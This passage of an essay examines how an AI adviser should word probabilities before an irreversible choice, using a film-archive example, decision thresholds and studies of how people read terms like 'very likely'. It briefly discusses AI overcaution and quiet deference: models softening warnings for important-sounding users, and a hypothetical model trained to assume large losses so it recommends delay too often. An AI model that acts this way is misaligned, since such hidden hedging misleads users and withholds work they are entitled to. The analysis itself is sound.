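Other philosophers argue that stakes affect what a person knows. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley describes Hannah, who plans to deposit her pay at the bank while driving home on a Friday. The queues are long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she thinks of coming back the next day. In one version, it hardly matters when she deposits the money. In the other, an important bill is due, her account is nearly empty, and her wife points out that banks change their hours. Stanley thinks Hannah knows the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second, although her evidence is the same.

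Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a similar view in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009). They hold that you know a claim only if it is well enough supported for you to act on it, so you don't know it if acting on it would be too risky. Many philosophers also accept Timothy Williamson's rule that people should assert only what they know. Together, these views mean that Hannah may say "The bank will be open tomorrow" when little depends on it, but should not say it when the bill is due.

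Critics reply that Hannah's knowledge is the same in both versions and that the bill only makes relying on that knowledge unwise. Experiments on how people use the word "know" have given mixed results. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose et al., 2019) tested bank stories in 16 countries and found little evidence that the stakes mattered. Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked people how many times a student must proofread an essay before knowing that it has no typos. The median answer was two when little depended on the essay and five when a good grade did. But his question was about how much evidence to collect, so people may have answered it by thinking about what a sensible student would do.

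Even if Stanley is right about Hannah, she can truthfully say in both versions that the bank will very likely be open, because it was open two weeks ago. Because his example concerns flat statements, it gives an adviser a reason to replace "The scans are complete" with "There is a 90% chance that the scans are complete" when the archive has the only copy, but no reason to lower the 90% to 75%. Stanley is willing to let stakes also affect what counts as a person's evidence, and so how probable things are on that evidence. But an adviser that worked this way would give the two archives different probabilities after reading the same log, and either archive would count its own losses twice if it combined them with its figure.

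### Learning from how people hedge

A hedge is wording that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status or discuss serious consequences, such as those of a bad financial decision. Hedging also protects their credibility if they turn out to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues want models to adapt how they express uncertainty to the user and the problem, partly because people with different attitudes to risk will act differently on the same hedged answer.

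They also want models to use similar expressions for similarly likely events. These two aims conflict if the model adapts to the archive with the only copy by calling a 90% chance "likely" instead of "very likely". They are compatible if it changes other things, such as how much it explains or whether it adds a number. People seem to do some of this already. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers preferred numbers more strongly when the consequences were more serious.

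A more basic problem with imitating people is that much of their hedging has little to do with likelihood. An employee who tells the boss that a plan "might have a small problem" may be sure that it will fail. Ulmer and colleagues found that role-play also changes how models express doubt. They gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, and often used both words and numbers. A monarch's presence doesn't make a trivia answer less likely to be right. A model that learned caution from human conversation could also learn deference, and then soften a warning because the user sounded important.

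### Counting the loss twice

Suppose the adviser has now compared a large sample of reels with their scans and is 98% sure that the scans are complete. It is also calibrated. For the archive with the only copy, where G = 1 and L = 30, the expected value of destroying the reels is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = +0.38,

which means the archive should destroy them. On Directive 203's scale, the right phrase is "almost certain".

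But the adviser softens its wording to "very likely" because the films could be lost. A careful reader at the archive looks up the phrase and finds that it means 80–95%. That whole range is below the 97% threshold, so the reader keeps the reels and the archive goes on using vault space it doesn't need. The threshold already allowed for the loss of 30, so softening the phrase counted that loss twice, and the archive missed out on an expected gain of 0.38.

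Even if readers were told that a system softens its wording as the stakes rise, they couldn't tell whether "very likely" meant a softened 98% or an ordinary 90%, and the right decision is different in each case.

The softened estimate also implies, oddly, that scanning contractors miss more footage when films are valuable. Jeffrey had a similar complaint about the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. He wrote that, as a general rule, it presupposes "a great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes". He accepted that the greatest possible caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had worked out when.

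Softening does help if the adviser is overconfident, as tests have often found language models to be. Suppose it says 98% but is right only 90% of the time when it says so. Destroying the only copy then loses the archive 2.1 on average, as it did at the adviser's original 90%. Here "very likely" happens to be the correct phrase, and it saves the archive from a bad decision. The possible benefit of softening, 2.1, is more than five times its possible cost, 0.38. If q is the chance that the adviser's 98% is accurate, and the alternative is that it is right 90% of the time, trusting the 98% pays only when

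0.38q − 2.1(1 − q) > 0,

or when q is above about 85%. Anyone less sure than that of a model's calibration has good reason to want a more cautious answer about the only copy.

This is a strong practical argument, but it supports correcting the estimate whatever the stakes. If the adviser is right only 90% of the time when it gives a figure of 98%, then 98% is also too high for the archive with the spare copy. An adviser with access to this record should give both archives a figure of 90%. The archive with the only copy will then keep its reels, while the other can still destroy its reels because it has a spare.

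The correction also works when the adviser is unsure of its record. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its 98% is accurate and a 20% chance that the true figure is 90%. Its overall probability is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 90% = 96.4%. This is just below the threshold for the only copy, so the archive keeps the reels without the adviser changing its estimate to suit the stakes.

Softening in proportion to the stakes can also correct too little. Suppose an archive has a loss of 5 and a threshold of 83%, and its adviser says 98% but is right only 75% of the time. If the adviser softens "almost certain" to "very likely", many readers will take that to mean about 88%, near the middle of the band, and destroy the reels. On average they will lose 0.5. The correction has to depend on how often the adviser is wrong, which can't be inferred from the value of the films.

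When nobody has measured an AI adviser's record on the kind of question a user is asking, the adviser can say so. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August. A softer adverb wouldn't tell the archive why the adviser is cautious, but "I have no track record with film scans" gives it a reason for doubt that it can act on, for example by asking a technician to check.

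### Which way is cautious?

The effect of hedging more when the stakes are high depends on which claim the adviser hedges. Suppose an archive is deciding whether to destroy film reels it has scanned, and there is a 90% chance that the scans are complete and a 10% chance that footage is missing. If the adviser writes that the scans are "probably" complete, the archive is more likely to keep the reels, but if it writes that there "might conceivably be a small gap somewhere", the archive is more likely to destroy them.

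People who tone down bad news about someone's finances out of politeness are hedging a warning, so an AI system that copies them could make users less careful. By contrast, students in a small experiment tended to use stronger probability terms for a hurricane than for equally likely snow flurries. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag surveyed 152 science undergraduates at Boston University and asked half of them to imagine that they were television weather forecasters. Some of these students described a 10% chance that a hurricane would strike near Boston, and others a 10% chance of early snow flurries, choosing from the seven terms that the IPCC used at the time. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but the students chose "medium likelihood", "likely" and "very likely" more often for the hurricane.

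On that scale, 10% is on the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so either term was correct. "Likely" meant at least 66%. Undergraduates playing forecasters are also a poor guide to what professionals do. Still, the higher stakes led these students to use words that mean higher probabilities, and Patt and Schrag found signs that listeners expect such exaggeration and discount it.

Telling the adviser to hedge proposals and sharpen warnings, so that its wording always favours the safer action, might work better for the archive, but only if keeping the reels is safe. Film studios used cellulose nitrate stock, which catches fire easily, until about 1950. If the reels are nitrate, keeping them could start a fire that destroys everything else in the vault. Suppose removing this danger raises the gain from destroying the reels from 1 to 10, while the loss from missing footage stays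 at 30. The threshold falls to 30/40, or 75%, so the adviser's original 90% is now enough, and destroying the reels has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6. An adviser that softens its wording because destruction is irreversible would steer the archive towards the worse choice.

In many decisions about irreversible actions, holding back can also cause irreversible harm. A surgeon can't put back an organ, but a patient who delays the operation can't undo the spread of a tumour. A report of incoming missiles is a reason to take cover and can also be an argument for counterattacking. Hedging the report makes both responses less likely.

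The two mistakes may also harm different people. Douglas points out that a toxicologist with a fixed number of laboratory animals can reduce false alarms about dioxin only by missing more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects harm public health. Countries that assumed dioxin was harmless below a certain dose set permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not make that assumption, such as the United States. Either policy could be called cautious, depending on whom it was meant to protect. At the archive, the finance director pays for the vault, while future historians would be the ones harmed by losing the footage. An adviser that picks a "cautious" phrase without explaining it has favoured one of them over the other.

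OpenAI recommends a different kind of caution for its models' own actions. When a model is unsure what a user wants, it should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. OpenAI's examples of irreversible mistakes include sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. In the archive case, an adviser could likewise ask whether another copy exists and whether the reels are nitrate before it recommends anything.

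## The same probability with a different recommendation

On the third view, the adviser gives both archives a probability of 90%, because the stakes aren't evidence about the scans. The higher stakes change the recommendation, how precisely the adviser states the probability, and what else it tells the archive. The adviser can still choose its probability words from a fixed scale, but it also has to say what to do.

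### What waiting is worth

So far the archive has chosen between destroying the reels and keeping them, but often it can also find out more first. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why this matters so much when an action is irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that someone could either develop or leave wild. An owner who leaves it wild this year can still build next year, but one who builds can't go back, even after learning that the wild land was worth more. Building therefore gives up the chance to act on later information, a loss that is easy to overlook. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss counts against building even for a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results.

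Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. People who base a decision on today's average estimates, and ignore what they could learn later, will choose the irreversible option too often.

The archive's case shows how this option value works. Suppose a full check costs 0.3, on the scale where emptying the vault is worth 1, and reveals for certain whether the scans are complete. The archive checks, then destroys the reels only if there are no gaps. It gains 1 nine times out of ten and always pays 0.3, so checking first is worth

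0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.6.

The loss from missing footage doesn't appear in this sum, because the archive never destroys reels whose scans have gaps.

| Loss if footage is missing | Destroy now | Keep for good | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (second copy elsewhere) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 30 (only copy) | −2.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The archive with a second copy should destroy its reels now, because skipping the check leads to an average loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is less than the check would cost. The archive with the only copy should check. The middle row shows the mistake that Henry described. With a loss of 5, the action threshold is 83%, so an adviser that compares only destroying and keeping will recommend destroying at 90%, even though checking first is worth 0.2 more.

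The option of checking therefore raises the bar for acting at once. If c is the cost of the check, destroying now is at least as good as checking first when (1 − p)L ≤ c, or

p ≥ 1 − c/L.

For losses of 2, 5 and 30, that gives 85%, 94% and 99%, compared with 67%, 83% and 97% when the archive can't check.

A poor check may not be worth doing. Suppose it still lowers the value by 0.3 but misses one incomplete set of scans in five. For the archive with the only copy, the value of checking first falls to 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 − 0.3 = 0, the same as keeping the reels for good. An adviser that recommends a check should therefore say how much the check could miss. Waiting can also do harm, as it would if the reels were flammable nitrate stock.

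### When "very likely" can't settle it

"Very likely" means 80–95%, so it can't settle a choice when the threshold falls inside that range, as the archive's 83% threshold did. The same problem arises if the archive has to decide today, with no time to check, and the loss would be nine times the gain, which puts the threshold at 90%.

How precise the adviser has to be depends on the threshold. When no check is possible, "very likely" is precise enough for both archives, because the whole range it covers is above the 67% threshold for the archive with a second copy and below the 97% threshold for the archive with the only copy. If a check is available, the threshold for the archive with a second copy rises to 85%, which is inside that range, so the adviser needs to give a number. An adviser often won't know the threshold in advance, so it is simplest to give a number whenever the action is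 irreversible.

A probability estimate can't always settle the choice either. At exactly 90%, with a loss of 9, destroying and keeping are equally good on average. If the adviser can only narrow its estimate to 85–95%, it should tell the archive that the evidence doesn't show which option is better, which is more useful than giving a falsely precise 91%.

### The advice in full

Besides the probability and the recommendation, this view would have an adviser include four things:

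- how sure the archive needs to be before acting
- the last moment at which it can turn back, which may come before the action itself, for example when it signs a contract with a shredding firm
- a reversible substitute, such as moving the reels to a rented store
- the evidence that would change the advice

The substitute needn't be perfect. If the store costs 0.5, moving the reels there is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is worse than checking first but better than keeping them in the vault or destroying the only copy without checking.

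Here is how an adviser that is 90% sure might write to the archives under each of the three views. With a fixed scale, both archives receive the same assessment:

> It is very likely (80–95%) that the scans are complete. I have moderate confidence in this judgement because most of the evidence is the contractor's own log. I am assuming the log lists every reel in the vault. Comparing 50 reels with their scans frame by frame could change my estimate considerably.

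An adviser that words things more cautiously as stakes rise might tell the archive with the second copy:

> The scans are complete, so you can destroy the reels.

It would tell the archive with the only copy:

> The scans are probably complete, but some footage might be missing. You may want to think carefully before you destroy the reels.

An adviser that keeps the probability fixed and changes the recommendation would tell the archive with the second copy:

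> I recommend destroying the reels once the other institution confirms that it still has its copy and will lend it. There is about a 90% chance that the scans are complete. If they have gaps, you can borrow the other copy and rescan it, so a full check would cost more than it is likely to save.

And it would tell the archive with the only copy:

> I recommend keeping the reels for now. There is about a 90% chance that the scans are complete, but you have the only copy, and you told me that missing footage would hurt you about 30 times as much as the extra space would help. You would need to be about 99% sure to skip a full check. I recommend having a technician compare every reel with its scan and destroying the reels only if there are no gaps. You can cancel the shredding until noon on Friday, but after that nobody can get the footage back. If the check will take longer, I recommend moving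 the reels to rented storage. My estimate rests mainly on the contractor's own log, so even a few faulty scans would lower it a lot.

The cautious message worries the curator of the only-copy archive without indicating how serious the risk is or what to do about it. A curator who badly wants the space could take "probably complete" as permission. The fixed-scale message is more informative, but the curator still has to work out that 80–95% isn't enough.

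### Asking before acting

People seem to weigh stakes when they decide whether to act or ask a question first. In the first of two experiments in *Act or Clarify* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only one type, such as soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. With eight drinks to list, they asked more often when the customer's taste was a toss-up than when it was nearly certain. With only four, uncertainty made them more likely to list everything but made no clear difference to how often they asked.

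The drawback in that experiment was the effort of a long answer. The second experiment varied how much harm a mistake would do, which is closer to the archive's problem. Its 120 participants read that someone had asked them to do something, such as fetch a pot from a kitchen cabinet, and rated how likely they were to act or to ask what the person meant. Opening the wrong cabinet would do little harm, but in another story they might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

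Participants rated asking higher and acting lower when mistakes had worse consequences. The estimated effect on asking was only 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 8.5. Uncertainty had a much larger effect, raising the rating for asking by about 20 points when a request had two possible meanings instead of one. Participants were rating imagined scenes, and their doubt was about what someone meant. The experiment is modest evidence that people ask more when a mistake would be worse, but it doesn't show that they ask as much as they should.

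Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the pattern with expected regret. Take the action that looks best now. For each way things might turn out, its regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that case. Expected regret is the average of those gaps, weighted by probability:

R = Σ P(g) × [best payoff in g − payoff of the chosen action in g],

where g stands for each possible situation. This is also the most that perfect information could be worth. In their model, the chance of asking rises smoothly with R:

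P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c))).

Here c is the level of regret at which someone is as likely to ask as not, and τ controls how sharply the chance of asking rises around c. The model fit the first experiment better than versions that left out cost or uncertainty, but it did not capture people's preference for whichever type of drink the story had mentioned last.

For the archive with a second copy, the expected regret is 0.2, the average loss from skipping the check. For the archive with the only copy, the best immediate choice is to keep them, and the expected regret is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because nine times out of ten keeping them would be unnecessary. The check is worthwhile for this archive because it can show when that caution isn't needed.

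The same calculation shows when the adviser should question the user. Suppose no check is possible and the adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that a second copy exists. If it doesn't ask, it should recommend keeping the reels, which is worth 0, because destroying them is worth (0.7 − 2.1)/2 = −0.7 on average. If it asks one short question, it can recommend destroying them only when there is a second copy, which is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on average.

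### Agents that stop before the last step

An AI agent can carry out an irreversible step itself, so its doubt has to affect what it does as well as what it writes. Abstention means declining to give an answer or a recommendation. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, the term also covers an agent's decision to pause before its next step, say what is missing and try to get it. They identify three situations that call for a pause:

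- The agent lacks information that the step requires. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", it needs to know which Sarah, how much and why.
- The agent can't confirm something the step depends on, such as whether an earlier action worked. It should make one limited check and hand over to a person if that fails.
- Nobody has clearly approved a binding or high-impact step. The agent should state the consequences and ask for approval.

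These triggers depend on what the step requires, not on how confident the agent is. If nobody has authorised the shredding, an agent that is 98% sure the archive wants its reels shredded must still ask. It can report the 98% unchanged while it waits.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current tests discourage such pauses, because an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked. They cite research showing that some graders give the same zero to an agent that abstains as to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In a preliminary trial with 144 scenarios and seven model families, they enforced pauses with separate software, which blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Usability on the authorised scenarios was 75–92%, so the pauses also hindered people who had already given permission, but the designers could adjust the balance.

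They also think mistakes in a chat are easier to recover from, because the user can read the answer, notice the error and discard it. That is true of many answers, but a curator who trusts a chatbot's "The scans are complete" may notice the error only after the shredding, which is as permanent as if an agent had ordered it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Neither developer has adopted a fixed scale of probability words, and both give much of their guidance on irreversibility as rules about actions.

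Anthropic's position is the clearer of the two. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the company wants its Claude models to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. That rules out downgrading 98% to "very likely" because films are precious, or presenting 90% as certainty. Claude should also avoid deliberately vague answers, though it may openly decline to answer. When it weighs possible harms, it should consider their reversibility, their severity and the number of people affected. It should take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for a human's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

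This is close to keeping the probability fixed and changing the recommendation. Askell and colleagues also reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and treat excessive caution as a real drawback. They worry that narrow training can have broad effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, may come to care more about covering itself than about the user. Training a model to soften its words whenever the stakes rise could carry the same risk.

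They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, which may be why they prescribe no vocabulary for probabilities. But they accept that clear rules make the most sense when mistakes are so severe that people need to predict and evaluate what the model does. That is a good argument for a fixed scale in advice about irreversible actions.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 is harder to classify. It calls for "heightened caution" and more explicit doubt in high-stakes situations, which could support cautious wording. But it also gives a rule of thumb that fits the third view better, which is that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. A model that lacks confidence can use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain why it can't give a confident answer.

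The same document ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking could encourage softer wording as stakes rise. Let h be what a model loses by hedging a right answer and w what it saves by hedging a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, hedging pays on average when (1 − p)w > ph, or

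p < w / (w + h).

If h is 1 and w is 4, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 80% sure. If higher stakes raise w to 19, it should hedge whenever it is less than 95% sure. A developer who rewarded models according to this ranking, and penalised serious mistakes more heavily, could unintentionally teach them to hedge more as stakes rise. A model that writes "about 90%" doesn't have to choose between sounding confident and hedging.

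OpenAI was much firmer about irreversible actions. A model should prefer steps that it can easily reverse, and before an irreversible one it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, a good response is to offer to archive them instead. Users and developers could not override this rule, whereas even the context of a conversation could override the guidance on expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the guidance on side effects as a set of considerations to balance against finishing a task quickly and well.

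In another example from the 2025 text, a user who is sick of their job asks for a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow. In the recommended response, the model reminds them that they are saving for a home, points out that a gap in income could delay the deposit, and offers alternatives. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. The model can do this without exaggerating the chance that things will go wrong.

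OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants models to be truthful about their uncertainty and to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both aims favour giving the user an honest probability and a separate recommendation. The revision also changed some defaults and retired much of the detailed style guidance, so the 2025 default against percentages may no longer apply. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the overall change may be modest.

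### Longer answers, unknown payoffs and hidden values

This kind of advice can get long. The full message to the archive that holds the only copy is 130 words, compared with 27 for the cautious one, and a busy curator may not finish reading it. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep answers short. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to one of its ChatGPT models had cut unnecessary caveats because they could interrupt the flow of conversation.

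But most of those 130 words are optional. The adviser can give the recommendation, the probability and the threshold in 24 words, fewer than the cautious version: "Don't destroy the reels yet. The scans are about 90% likely to be complete, and you would need 99% to skip a full check." The adviser must also include the deadline, since after Friday there is no time to ask about it, but can explain the rest if the archive asks.

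A more serious difficulty is that few users can say how many times more a loss would matter to them than a gain. Even in the experiments on asking questions, Tsvilodub and colleagues found no obvious common scale for comparing a tediously long answer with a broken door. It is harder still to compare a lost film with some empty shelves, or a surgical risk with years of pain.

The adviser often needs only a rough comparison. At 90%, if the burden of checking is 0.3, checking first is the best choice for any loss above 3, whether it is 10 or 10,000. So the adviser can ask whether losing footage would be more than three times as bad as the extra space would be good. A curator with the only copy of a film can probably answer at once. If the answer is unclear, the adviser can say, "I recommend destroying the reels now only if losing footage would be less than three times as bad for you as the extra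 space would be good." This works less well when the user's answer changes from day to day, or when the loss would fall on someone else.

An adviser's recommendation can also hide the adviser's own values. If the adviser assumes a loss of 30 without telling the archive, "Don't destroy the reels yet" looks like a finding about the films when it partly reflects how bad the adviser considers the loss. A company afraid of lawsuits might train its model to assume large losses everywhere. The model would then recommend delay far too often, and checking its probabilities wouldn't reveal the problem because they would still be perfectly calibrated.

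Stating the assumed loss and who supplied it makes this bias easier to spot. An archivist who reads "I have assumed that missing footage would cost you 30 times what you would gain" can reply that the reels are duplicates of old newsreels and the right figure is 2. The adviser should then reverse its recommendation but keep its probability estimate at 90%. The adviser still chooses which alternatives to mention and which consequences to describe first, and stating a threshold doesn't reveal an option it left out.

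## Whether readers take probability words as they were meant

All three approaches rely on the reader understanding the adviser's words roughly as the adviser meant them. A fixed scale doesn't help much if one curator takes "very likely" to mean 70% and another takes it to mean 98%. An adviser that softens its wording as the stakes rise can't know how far the softer phrase will move the reader's estimate. An adviser that keeps its probability fixed and changes its recommendation still has to communicate the probability. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such phrases for decades, mostly by asking them what number a phrase stands for. The number people give is the phrase's decoded probability.

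### One phrase, many numbers

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how members of the public read health information in English. The table gives its pooled averages for five phrases and the lowest and highest individual answers.

| Phrase | Pooled average | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|
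| rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| common | 59% | 10–100% |
| probable | 70% | 20–100% |
| very likely | 84% | 20–100% |

The last column exaggerates the usual disagreement, because one extreme answer can widen a range, and only four studies reported individual answers. But the averages also varied between studies, from 75% to 93% for "very likely". The pooled figure of 84% fits Directive 203's band of 80–95%, but the variation can still affect a decision. An archive with an action threshold of 83% should keep its reels at 75% and destroy them at 93%, and "very likely" could suggest either figure.

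Medicine leaflets produce larger errors. European guidelines define a "common" side effect as one that affects 1–10% of patients and a "rare" one as affecting 0.01–0.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 patients who took statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 8%. For "rare" the averages were 18% and 2%. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten studies and also found that "common" raised people's estimates by about 35 percentage points compared with a number, and "rare" by about 10.

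Those patients understood English, but the guidelines give "common" a meaning that few people outside the pharmaceutical industry would expect, and readers can't tell from the word alone that it is being used in a special sense. The definitions in Directive 203 are closer to ordinary usage, so its readers should make smaller mistakes.

Overestimating a risk can also do harm. Suppose a thorough check leaves a 0.05% chance that footage is missing, and the adviser calls such gaps "rare". The archive with the only copy can accept a risk of up to about 3%. If its curator takes "rare" to mean 10%, the archive keeps the reels and gives up an expected gain of 0.98.

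Misunderstanding probability words is more serious for patients. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, asked 49 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons in south-east England how they described risks. Most said they used words more often than numbers. They listed 84 expressions, 56 of which were each listed by only one surgeon. In a second study, 44 surgeons and 60 members of the public estimated the probability each of the ten most popular expressions conveyed, and the public gave higher figures for all ten. A patient who overestimates a risk might refuse an operation that would have helped.

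Professionals also disagree with each other. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 of the 24 forecasters at Scotland's avalanche service how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if a forecast said that triggering one was "likely". The answers ranged from 8 to 64 and averaged 48, and ten forecasters said 50 or fewer. Skiers and climbers averaged 50 on the same question, but individual answers varied widely in both groups.

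Asking for a count of slopes probably lowered those figures, since members of the public gave higher numbers when Ebert and colleagues asked for a percentage chance instead. Forecasters also know that any one slope seldom avalanches, so a 10% chance may seem high to them. Neither point explains why forecasters at the same service, answering the same question, differed by as much as 56 slopes in 100.

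### Why the misunderstanding goes unnoticed

According to reviews cited by van der Bles and colleagues, each person interprets probability words fairly consistently, though some studies have found less consistency. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, while another always takes it to mean at least 75%. Someone who always reads a word the same way has little reason to suspect that others read it differently. Teigen cites research, including a study of auditors, in which people disagreed about what such words meant more widely than most of them seemed to realise.

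The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten named the result an "illusion of communication". Sherman Kent's board was under that illusion about "serious possibility" until an outsider asked for odds. A curator who misreads "very likely" won't ask the adviser what it means, because the sentence already seems clear. An AI adviser therefore has to explain its terms without being asked.

### Putting the definition in the sentence

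Institutions usually print their definitions in a table at the front or back of a report. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether that works. They showed 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each statement, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the analysts had in mind. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to Directive 203's table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

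| What readers saw | Overlap with the directive's range | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figure measures how closely readers' ranges matched the official range, not how many readers got the meaning right. For each answer, Wintle and colleagues divided the span shared by the reader's range and the official range by the total span the two covered. The official range for "very likely" is 80–95%. If a reader thinks it means 70–90%, the shared span is 80–90% and the total span is 70–95%, so the score is 10/25, or 40%. A narrow answer can score low even if it lies entirely inside the official range. For example, 85–90% scores only 5/15, or 33%. The last column of the table is a better guide to how many readings were wrong. Without definitions,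 about four in ten best estimates fell outside the official range, and with brackets, about two in ten did.

The link and the pop-up had little effect because people didn't use them much. Fewer than half of those who had the link clicked it, and those who did clicked for an average of two statements out of eight. The pop-up did no better at first, though the people who used it did so more often. These people were volunteers in a study, and their instructions pointed out the feature. A curator in a hurry is even less likely to look up a scale on a developer's website. So an AI adviser that uses a fixed scale has to repeat the range every time it uses a term.

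People also disagreed more about the negative terms. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". "The scans are very likely complete" should therefore confuse readers less than "It is very unlikely that footage is missing", although both mean a 5–20% chance of a gap on the directive's scale.

### Phrases that carry advice

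"Some chance" and "not certain" can describe the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. Teigen calls this directionality. "Some chance", "possible" and "likely" point towards an event, while "not certain", "doubtful" and "unlikely" point away from it. When people have to give reasons, they mention a tennis player's strengths to explain why she has a chance of winning, and her opponent's strengths to explain why her victory is uncertain.

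In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants advised a woman who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of them recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

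An adviser that is 90% confident an archive's scans are complete could say they are "very likely" complete or "not completely certain" to be complete. The first phrase encourages the archive to destroy the reels, and the second encourages it to keep them. An adviser that hedges more as the stakes rise may switch from the first kind of phrase to the second, and so change its recommendation without admitting it or stating what loss it has assumed.

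A fixed scale has a similar problem. Directive 203 labels a 30% chance of disaster "unlikely", which draws attention to the chance that the disaster won't happen and may sound reassuring. Kent had the same worry about "improbable".

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) had people rate a financial adviser's forecast about a company's shares. Participants found "unlikely" clearer as advice than as a statement of probability, while the reverse was true of "about a 25% chance". Collins and Mandel suggest that experts give forecasts in numbers and support their advice with explicit arguments. This approach is close to keeping the probability fixed and changing the recommendation.

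### When "unlikely" sounds like "never"

Standard scales commonly put "unlikely" somewhere between 10% and 45%. But when people see a range of possible results and have to pick an unlikely one, they tend to choose a value outside the range. If forecasters expect the sea to rise by 50–90 cm, for example, people give 1 metre as an improbable rise, although its probability is close to zero. Teigen calls this the extremity effect.

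Suppose the archive's contractor has lost between zero and ten minutes of film on past projects, and the adviser estimates a 20% chance of losing more than eight minutes this time. If the adviser calls such a loss "unlikely", the curator may think it means a loss that has never happened before and not plan for it.

Adding a number after the word doesn't reliably solve this. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that compared "unlikely", "20% chance" and the two together in either order. Harris and colleagues report that the problem persisted when the number came second and eased somewhat when it came first. Readers may form an impression from the first expression and revise it too little. An adviser that uses both should therefore write "a 20% chance (unlikely)", though most institutions put the word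 first.

### Objections to numbers

A figure of 90% can look like the result of a calculation even if the adviser has only read a contractor's log. Budescu and Wallsten argue that a statement should be no more precise than the evidence behind it. Teigen notes that an exact figure can make a speaker less believable when nobody could have calculated it.

Staff at a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection when Alan Barnes had its analysts add scores out of ten to their probability words between 2004 and 2011. According to Wintle and colleagues, staff feared that numbers, especially percentages, would look like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that they got used to the scores and paid more attention to their judgements. He had promoted the scheme, so his account isn't independent evidence, but it shows that analysts can work this way for years.

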